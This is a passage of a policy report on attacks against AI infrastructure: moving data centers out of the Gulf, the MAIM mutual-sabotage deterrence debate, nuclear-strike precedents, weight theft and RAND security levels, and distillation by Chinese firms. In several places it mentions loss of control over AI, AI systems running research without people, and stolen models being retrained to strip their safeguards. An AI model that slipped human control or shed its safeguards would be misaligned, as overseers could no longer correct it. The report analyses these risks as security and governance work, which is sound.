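If companies move AI compute out of range of likely attackers, the United States and other safe countries with spare electricity are the most likely to gain the investment and the chips. They would also have more control over foreign users, since a country can restrict who uses the servers it hosts.

The United States may not be able to host every data center project that leaves the Gulf. Brookings notes that connecting a large data center to the grid can take years in some parts of the country, and that some counties have already stopped approving new ones. A project canceled in Abu Dhabi might therefore move to a third country or not be built at all. A delay at the Emirati campus would have little effect on the pace of frontier AI at first, because its initial 200 megawatts are only 2 percent of the capacity of the campus that OpenAI leased in August.

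Users in the Gulf could still reach AI models abroad. A bank in Dubai can send its questions to a server in Frankfurt and wait slightly longer for the answers. Organizations that must keep their data inside the country would lose more, because they can't switch to a foreign server. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said the first gigawatt would be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Without that gigawatt, the UAE would depend more on other countries for AI.

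The threat could also weaken the UAE's bargain with Washington, in which it gave up its AI ties with China in return for American technology. If American companies hesitate to install the chips there, the UAE has less reason to keep its side of the bargain. If it returned to Chinese suppliers, an Iranian threat to American data centers could end up spreading Chinese AI, though there are no reports that the UAE is reconsidering.

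### Which work can be done abroad?

Brookings asks which AI assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It considers the question of whether the United States should allow its companies to build frontier AI data centers abroad too simple. Companies already run AI services in many countries, partly to give users faster answers from nearby servers. Brookings hasn't yet said what should go where. The last column below is an inference from the risks it describes, not its recommendation.

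| Workload | Reason to put it abroad | Main danger | Plausible answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training frontier models | Cheap power, fast construction | Loss of a large cluster that takes years to replace | Safe, closely allied countries only |
| Inference for AI research | Spare computing | Theft of weights and unpublished methods | The same as for training |
| Inference for ordinary users | Faster answers | Outages and theft of weights | Many countries, with backup elsewhere |
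| The host government's own data | Local law may require it | Attacks on a military target | Inside the host country, hardened |

Even ordinary inference, which seems the easiest work to place abroad, requires putting a copy of the model in another country. An attacker who can't get into a laboratory in California might find it easier to get into a rented building overseas, or to recruit someone who works there. A company could reduce this danger by running only its older or smaller models at the riskier sites, but customers there would then get weaker AI than customers at home.

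Brookings is also concerned that a host government could use its control over a data center to pressure Washington in a dispute, and moving thousands of chips out would be slow and expensive. It compares this, with reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. If enough training capacity ended up in one foreign region, the United States might feel obliged to defend that region militarily. A contract that limits what the host does with the servers can't protect them from drone attacks by a third country.

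Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google has a stake in the findings because it has data centers in the Gulf. Brookings plans to publish the findings in stages until about May 2027. By then, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi should be running.

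## Would states attack a rival's AI program, and would it work?

Iran and Ukraine attacked data centers during wars that had already begun. A preventive attack on an AI program would instead aim to stop a rival from building a new AI system. Governments already use export controls for this purpose, but none is publicly known to have bombed or sabotaged an AI laboratory for it. A state that feared for its survival might try. Attacks on nuclear programs suggest that this would delay the rival, which might then continue the work in places that are harder to find.

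### The argument for mutual sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and his company makes the Merops interceptor. Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, and that the threat of sabotage can deter them all from trying. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

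States might attack a rival's AI program because they fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most plausible route to this advantage is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next, so that a small lead could become permanent. The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies.

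Rivals would therefore want to interfere, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they can. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and most laboratories have poor security. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly degrade a training run, then launch open cyberattacks. If these failed, it could bomb data centers or power plants, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side time to back down.

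In theory, the leader foresees this and holds back, because it has less reason to bid for dominance if it expects rivals to ruin the attempt. The two sides can then agree on inspections and on which kinds of research to avoid, and each can enforce the agreement by threatening sabotage.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But under MAIM, states would act before being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American strikes on Iran's nuclear program, which came before Iran had a bomb.

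### When is holding back the better choice?

A simple game helps show how bad sabotage must be for the threat to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use it in *Against racing to AGI* to describe the view they oppose, that each country should race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as people at all intellectual tasks). If two states both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

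Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers only to rank the outcomes, but suppose the numbers measured real gains. A state that races alone gets 4 points if sabotage fails and x points if it succeeds. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, the state gets 4(1 − s) + xs points on average. When x is 2, the average is 4 − 2s, which is less than the 3 points for mutual restraint if sabotage works more than half the time.

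The result depends heavily on x. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organization RAND, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its program as by having it sabotaged. In the game, this makes x equal to 3. Racing then yields 4 − s, which never falls below 3, so a state might as well race and risk the sabotage.

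Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that races anyway would lose more than its program. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, and its rivals could justify harsher measures because it had ignored their warnings. They also argue that MAIM could be useful even if a determined rival keeps going, since threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it toward safer ones. That may well be true, but it is a much smaller benefit than preventing a bid for dominance.

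### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) divides the argument into three premises to estimate how likely all this is. Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. Delaney also notes that Russia may have a stronger motive than China because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI.

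| Premise | Estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a military one | Some nuclear missiles would probably survive any attempt to disable them |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | Governments take great risks to survive | China fears retaliation and has no obvious moment to act |
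| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Most Americans would rather avoid nuclear war than dominate the world | Leaders may think China is bluffing, or that backing down looks weak |

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent. The three inputs are Delaney's own judgments, so it helps to see how much the result changes when someone disagrees with one.

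| Change to the estimates | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25% |
| First premise at 90% | 32% |
| Second premise at 30% | 13% |
| Third premise at 90% | 38% |
| All three at 80% | 51% |

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the probability of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), so one strong objection is enough to make MAIM unlikely. For MAIM to have an even chance, three equally likely premises would each need a probability of about 79 percent.

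The same estimates imply a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that Chinese attacks seriously delay American AI. This combines the 25 percent chance of success with a 17 percent chance that the attacks cause a serious delay but the United States refuses to back down. The danger of a major war is greatest if the United States refuses.

Delaney treats the premises as largely independent. Multiplying the probabilities would be correct even if they weren't, as long as each estimate took the earlier premises as given, as Delaney's wording does. But people find such estimates hard to make. Delaney acknowledges, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate hard.

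Suppose there is an even chance that the United States is timid or tough, and that China can tell which. If it is timid, China attacks 90 percent of the time and the Americans back down 80 percent of the time. If it is tough, China attacks 30 percent of the time and the Americans back down 40 percent of the time. The chances of attacking and of backing down still average 60 percent each, but MAIM now succeeds 29 percent of the time, because China attacks mostly when it will work. Dependence could also lower the result. Suppose instead that half the time superintelligence looks so valuable that China attacks at 90 percent and the Americans back down at only 40, and that otherwise the figures are 30 and 80. MAIM then succeeds 21 percent of the time. In these examples, dependence changes the result less than a serious disagreement over one premise would.

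The second premise requires attacks that cause a real delay. If China's threats alone persuaded the United States to hold back, that would count as a failure in Delaney's calculation, even though deterrence would have worked without an attack. The 25 percent figure may therefore be too low, although most of the objections below suggest that it is too high.

### Knowing when to attack

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers favor an international halt to advanced AI. Its essay *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, others must be able to see it cross, and both sides must understand where the line is. The attacker also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened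 loss must exceed what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about losses.

MIRI's main objection is that the red line would be hard to monitor and enforce. A model that programs better is usually better at AI research too, so a laboratory can approach a recursion without any visible decision to do so. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and people keep finding ways to improve models after training ends. A foreign spy agency has to judge all this from outside. The leader can also advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war.

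Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation entirely by themselves would be a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive, but nobody has taken down the American power grid.

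The grid is a poor comparison, however, because everyone would know if a cyberattack blacked out Chicago, and only the response would be uncertain. Rivals may not know whether a recursion is happening inside a guarded data center. Uncertainty about punishment can make a rival careful, but a state that can't tell whether an offense has occurred may attack a country that did nothing unusual.

Whether a state could attack in time also depends on how fast AI advances. MIRI warns that recursive self-improvement might finish before anyone could react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years. Delaney points out that MAIM requires progress fast enough to give the United States a decisive lead but slow enough not to catch China by surprise.

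Inspections would reduce the uncertainty, and Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because to gain the right to inspect, a state would have to threaten a response to activity it can't see. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary industry, and MIRI thinks that kind of blackmail has no precedent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, mild sabotage would itself signal to the rival that it had gone too far.

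That answer conflicts with something else Hendrycks and Khoja say. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questioned whether victims would know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it doesn't matter, since the risk of sabotage deters even when nobody can trace it. That may be true, but sabotage can only work as a message if the victim knows who sent it, and a failed training run won't warn a laboratory off if its engineers blame a software bug.

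In an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the danger of miscalculation to be greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that leaders may be reluctant to take large risks when they can't tell how great or how close the danger is.

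### Reaching enough of the computers

An attacker that knew when to strike would still have to do enough damage. By the f × T formula used for Russia's lost months of work, China would have to disable roughly half of American AI compute for a year, or a quarter of it for two years, to cause Delaney's six-month delay.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI raises similar doubts about software that destroys hardware. AI chips sit in many buildings, come in different designs and belong to different companies, so operators would probably notice an attack and switch machines off before it spread far. Corrupting a training run would achieve even less, because engineers can go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

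Delaney counters that AI compute is now highly concentrated, which makes it easy to sabotage. Moving it underground or spreading it out would delay the leader, as the Emirati campus may show, and the follower could use that time to catch up. China might also hide malicious code in American models, or just claim to have done so. If the Pentagon couldn't trust its best model, it would hesitate to use it for anything military. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could destroy electronics across much of the United States, but it would destroy much more than AI, and a president might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

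A MIRI author has taken part in tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, in which players often had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's projects. Both countries kept advancing, but more slowly. The author had yet to see spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development altogether, but concedes that the sample is limited. Tabletop exercises also can't establish how quickly a company would repair a damaged data center.

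### War between nuclear powers

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes its consequences outweigh its benefits. Denial tends to be more stable because it threatens only the project. If sabotage only delays a rival, MAIM has to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which makes it much more dangerous.

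Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough and a false alarm could start a war. Mazarr argues that peace held in the Cold War because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to a threat. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

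Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligence, misread its progress and consider sabotage even if nobody had ever thought of MAIM, so it is better to have agreed steps and regular talks. They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for the problem it is meant to solve. But a government that writes sabotage into its doctrine will also train people and buy weapons for it, and look for occasions to use it. We can only guess whether the agreed steps would calm a crisis more than these preparations would inflame it.

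*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high both in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI programs and in one where the United States runs a national project to build advanced AI first. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as medium under threats of sabotage but high under the national project, because sabotage would slow everyone down. Someone who thinks runaway AI is the greater danger could therefore accept MAIM despite its faults.

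### Catching up instead

China may never need to attack if it can stay close behind. Wildeford and Delaney put it only months behind in AI. A follower can copy published methods, hire people, and distill or steal a stronger model. Delaney's main doubt is that China has fewer chips, so it couldn't run as many copies of the same model.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would turn those few months into a lead that no follower could close. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others, and he thinks discoveries will still take years of testing and manufacturing to produce real power. If he is right, a rival would not face a single moment when it had to choose between attack and defeat. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts also think of the competition this way, and care as much about applying AI as about having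 the best model.

This disagreement is the most important because it determines whether Delaney's first premise holds. If AI power builds up gradually, China has little reason to run the risks in the other two premises. Whether a state would attack also depends on what its leaders believe, which may be wrong. Clark (2025), reviewing a RAND paper on preventive attack in *Import AI 430*, warns that advisers who persuade leaders that powerful AI will transform the world may help them prepare for it, but could also convince them that a rival's program is worth starting a war to stop.

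### Strikes as an American option

The United States could also fall behind. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is close or already exists and examines how this would change competition with China. Stokes writes that if a surprise breakthrough put China on course to reach AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before the system is finished.

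Stokes's formal recommendation is more modest: an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene." Stokes also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary, says critics widely called the idea reckless. The entry's title makes the strikes sound like a plan, but Stokes's report treats them as an option to examine.

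The report's own analysis weakens the case for an attack. Stokes argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and sometimes couldn't. Stokes also finds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If so, the United States would probably have time to catch up, and bombing a nuclear power to save that time would be very hard to justify. Running an exercise would be an inexpensive way to find this out before a crisis.

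In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They consider a state more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting it. In that case the leader would attack the follower, the reverse of the attack MAIM describes, perhaps after AGI had already given the leader better weapons and a better chance of winning. A weaker rival's threat of sabotage would do little to prevent such an attack.

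### Promising restraint

If rivals might start a war because they fear the leader in AI, the leader can try to reduce that fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival as states. They think this would serve American interests because a war with a rival of similar strength would do great harm even to the winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable, even though this made it less able to win a war.

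Promises of restraint are hard to believe, and Patell and Guest identify two problems that AI makes worse. First, power can shift. A penalty such as a damaged reputation would restrain the United States today, but it might matter little if the country became overwhelmingly strong. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until then. Second, intentions can change. Even if China trusted the current president, it would have to trust later ones too, and believe that none of them would change their minds once domination became easy. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it.

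Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would change what the United States can do. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behavior. Delaney suggests going further and having the AI block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule, though the United States may not want to constrain itself that much. More speculative mechanisms would make it impossible to violate other countries' sovereignty, but some depend on technology that nobody has invented.

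Partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival's fear also rests on several premises. Suppose China gives even odds to each of three: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, and that it would use it against China. The chance of all three is then 12.5 percent. If American measures cut the last estimate to 25 percent, the combined chance falls to about 6 percent. Patell and Guest don't claim to know where the threshold for war lies, but a government near it might be persuaded to wait. They concede that a rival certain of American superiority and hostility would probably not be reassured.

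Mazarr wants the two countries to promise formally that they won't attack each other's AI. He would back this up by dispersing, hiding and defending data centers so that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile, and by continuing to invest in AI to avoid falling far behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience over winning the race or slowing it down.

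This leads to opposite advice about data centers. MAIM requires them to stay visible and vulnerable, so Delaney says its supporters should want them built in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people, and without the highest level of cybersecurity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that security would have to fall in a narrow range, good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough to let foreign governments in. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard would also be easier to steal from.

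### What attacks did to nuclear programs

States have attacked each other's nuclear programs since the Second World War, so these attacks offer a test of whether prevention works.

| Target | Attack | Direct result | Later events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vemork heavy-water plant, Norway, under German control | Commandos and bombers in 1943; a bomb on a ferry in 1944 | Interrupted production, then loss of most of the remaining stock | Germany never had a working reactor |
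| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israeli aircraft, June 1981 | Loss of the reactor before it started up | Iraq began a secret weapons program |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Israeli aircraft, September 2007 | Loss of the reactor before it started up | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | The Stuxnet computer worm, exposed in 2010 | Damage to about 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach | Iran replaced them and kept enriching |
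| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Severe damage | Iran limited inspections; war resumed in 2026 |

The raids on the Vemork heavy water plant in Norway slowed a German project that was unlikely to produce a bomb anyway. The plant was the main source of the heavy water that German scientists wanted for a reactor. But the German army had already concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the government never invested nearly as much as the United States did. The raids look like a success because Germany never got the bomb. The Allies took the German program very seriously, and any preventive attacker that overestimates its rival risks attacking a program that was unlikely to succeed.

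The 1981 raid on Osirak has had the most influence on later thinking. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to reconstruct what happened to Iraq's nuclear program. She found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, uranium enrichment. But it also triggered a covert weapons program that hadn't existed before, by giving Saddam Hussein a reason to commit to one. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

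Syria is the best case for preventive attack. Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had built secretly with North Korean help, and Syria denied that the reactor had ever existed. The denial probably helped prevent a war, since President Assad didn't have to avenge the loss of a reactor he said he never had. Syria also depended on foreigners for the technology, and four years later it fell into a civil war, so an attacker could hardly count on such favorable conditions again.

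Stuxnet made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI cites the figure of 11 percent of centrifuges to show how little even a very sophisticated cyberattack may accomplish. If Iran went without that share for a year, it lost about 1.3 months of work by the f × T formula. The true effect may have been larger, because engineers work more slowly when they can't trust their instruments. Stuxnet had a clear advantage over bombing because it didn't start a war.

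The strikes of June 2025 were much heavier, but officials still disagreed over how long they had delayed Iran's nuclear program. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the attack, and in the following months international inspectors couldn't confirm where it was. Destroying machines is of limited use if the material they produced survives. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the American effort to stop Iran as ongoing. Five months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. That war wasn't only about nuclear weapons, but it suggests that the June strikes hadn't resolved the dispute over Iran's program.

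Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which covers 1941 to 2000, found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or to consider it, if they had recently fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. Their *Attacking the Atom* (2011) found that strikes can delay a program in some circumstances. Together with Braut-Hegghammer's findings, this suggests that an attacker should expect to gain time and should plan how to use it.

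The record offers much less evidence about attacks on a nuclear power, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, when China was poor, isolated and without a bomb, and asked the Soviet Union whether it would cooperate. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. If the United States held back then, either country would have to be very afraid to bomb the other's data centers now.

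### How an AI program differs from a nuclear one

A nuclear program usually has a bottleneck, such as a reactor or a stock of enriched uranium, that an attacker can find and destroy. The closest thing in AI is a large cluster of chips. But bombing a cluster doesn't destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, and a well-prepared American or Chinese company has many more places to move its work than Yandex had. Attacking the supply of new chips might cause a longer delay than attacking the chips already in use.

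An AI data center's purpose is also harder to judge from outside than a nuclear facility's. Enriching uranium to 90 percent has few civilian uses, and nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can measure. AI chips, however, can train a customer-service model one week and an automated researcher the next. The same chips may also serve banks and hospitals, in which case an attack would immediately harm civilians, and the victim would probably treat it as an attack on its whole economy.

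Hiding an AI program also has different drawbacks from hiding a nuclear one. Iraq could hide a slow weapons program for years because a bomb would still be useful if it came late. An AI project that splits its chips among small hidden sites trains less efficiently and may fall behind rivals who work in the open. An attack could still provoke a reaction similar to the one that followed Osirak. American AI companies already spend enormous sums, but they compete with one another and answer to investors. A foreign attack could persuade Congress to combine them into a single protected national program, which is roughly what the attacker would have feared.

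A short delay may be worth more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Six months gains little for a country that wants to keep a neighbor from ever having the bomb, but it would let a country six months behind in AI draw level, provided it can keep working while its rival repairs the damage. MIRI's objection that sabotage only delays is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least when the lead is small. But a small lead also gives the follower less reason to attack, and the victim would surely try to damage the attacker's data centers in return. Both countries would lose time, and the gain would go to whichever could replace its chips faster, or to a third country that had stayed out of the fight.

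## How do spying and hacking spread AI?

A state that trails in AI can copy its rival's work, which costs less than bombing it and is much less likely to start a war. It can steal the weights of a finished model, steal the methods or chip designs behind it, hire or recruit people who know them, or distill the model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. Distillation has left the most public evidence. It has helped Chinese developers, but it probably isn't the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American ones.

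| Route | What the taker gains | What it still lacks | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing weights | The whole model | Chips to run it; later versions | Leaks, but no well-documented theft of a frontier model by a state |
| Stealing methods or chip designs | More performance from the same chips, or a head start in designing new ones | Computing for training; factories | A hack of OpenAI; the conviction of a former Google engineer |
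| Hiring or recruiting insiders | Tacit knowledge | The former employer's equipment, suppliers and later discoveries | Chinese recruitment of chip engineers |
| Distillation | Selected skills, cheaply | Most of the training work, and the chips for it | Published papers; American accusations against six companies |

### Stealing a finished model

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy exactly as good as the owner's model on the day of the theft. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, but doesn't get the owner's later improvements.

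A state that steals a model also needs chips to run it, though it could find enough for use on a modest scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so one copy needs at least 18 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Yandex's three supercomputers have about 3,700 A100s and could hold some 200 copies of a model this size. That might be enough for a hacking unit or an army's analysts, but not for a whole country's businesses.

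The documented cases are leaks, not state espionage. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. A state that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that no state has done so.

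### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

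The report identifies 38 ways to attack, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive cowrote it. Because the weights are so large, one defense is to limit how fast data can leave the data center. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 16 days to extract the 1.4 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3, and the defenders might notice in that time.

By their own accounts, the leading laboratories have not aimed for the top of this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop most attackers but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, so the standard falls short of SL4. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends SL2 for models with certain dangerous hacking skills and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models and do not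 describe Google's current security. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that concluded that neither the laboratories nor existing data centers could prevent a state from stealing weights.

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for reaching SL5 with existing technology. The design divides the data center into isolated parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most sensitive components behave as intended. According to SecurityWeek, RAND had doubted in 2024 that current methods could secure future models that needed to interact with the internet. The new design mostly avoids that problem by restricting the internet connection.

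The restrictions also limit who could use such a building. Its software is fixed, few people may enter, and it exchanges little data with the outside world. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response, where a few trusted users might accept these limits. A company serving millions of people couldn't easily operate under them. The design covers only inference, so a laboratory would have to protect the copies it is still training equally well, or a thief could steal one of those instead.

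### Stealing methods and chip designs

A stolen method can be worth more than stolen weights to a developer with few chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year behind would need 2.8 times less computing for the same result if it stole the latest ones, as if it had nearly tripled its chips. The gain disappears once someone publishes the method or the developer discovers it independently.

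Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and an important one may fit in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain these methods. The experts they consulted thought the ways that involve people, including employees who talk too freely, were highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to states.

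The main defense is to let each employee know only part of the work. At the two highest levels, a laboratory might also have to vet its staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communication. This would slow its research, because scientists solve problems more slowly when they can't discuss them with each other. The threat of spying could therefore delay frontier AI even if nobody steals anything.

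In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their work and took details of the company's technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Google lost more sensitive material to an employee. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a software engineer who had worked at Google with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. The software could help a company run other chips more efficiently, but the chip designs are less useful in China, where manufacturers can't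 yet make the most advanced chips in large numbers.

### Hiring people who know how it works

An experienced engineer who changes jobs brings tacit knowledge to the new employer, such as which experiments failed. The move is usually legal, even when the new employer is a foreign competitor. It becomes a crime if the engineer takes confidential documents or secretly works for the competitor before leaving.

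China has recruited former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that some of them had helped a laboratory in Shenzhen build a prototype of such a machine. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings who testified to Congress about AI theft, thinks commercial use is probably years away. The case supports Andrea and Mauro Gilli's argument about tacit knowledge, but also shows how a country can gain that knowledge by recruiting people who have it. The engineers brought their experience, but not the network of suppliers that makes ASML's mirrors and lasers.

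Recruiting is probably less important for AI models than for chips, because China already has many people who can train models. Chan notes that up to half of the researchers at leading AI conferences in 2022 were Chinese. They learn much of what they need from published papers.

### How distillation works

To distill OpenAI's o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of its answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They described this openly in a 2024 paper. The paper is one of more than 300 documents that Reuters reviewed for a November 2026 article, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

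Limits on China's access to chips make distillation more attractive there. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it lets developers reuse the result of one expensive query. According to MyJoyOnline, researchers linked to the Chinese military also use American models' answers to train small, specialized models that can run on local computers. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers still need advanced chips.

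Distillation is common around the world and is not itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, so a company that does this without permission may be breaking a contract. Whether it is also stealing intellectual property is disputed. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when the White House accused Moonshot of theft in July 2026, several AI experts replied that nobody holds a copyright on a model's output.

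### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In a joint advisory, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They described fraudulent accounts, intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and attempts to obtain the reasoning that American companies hide from users. Moonshot allegedly collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models from mid-2025 on, and Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

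The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness," a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but don't tell companies to distill American models.

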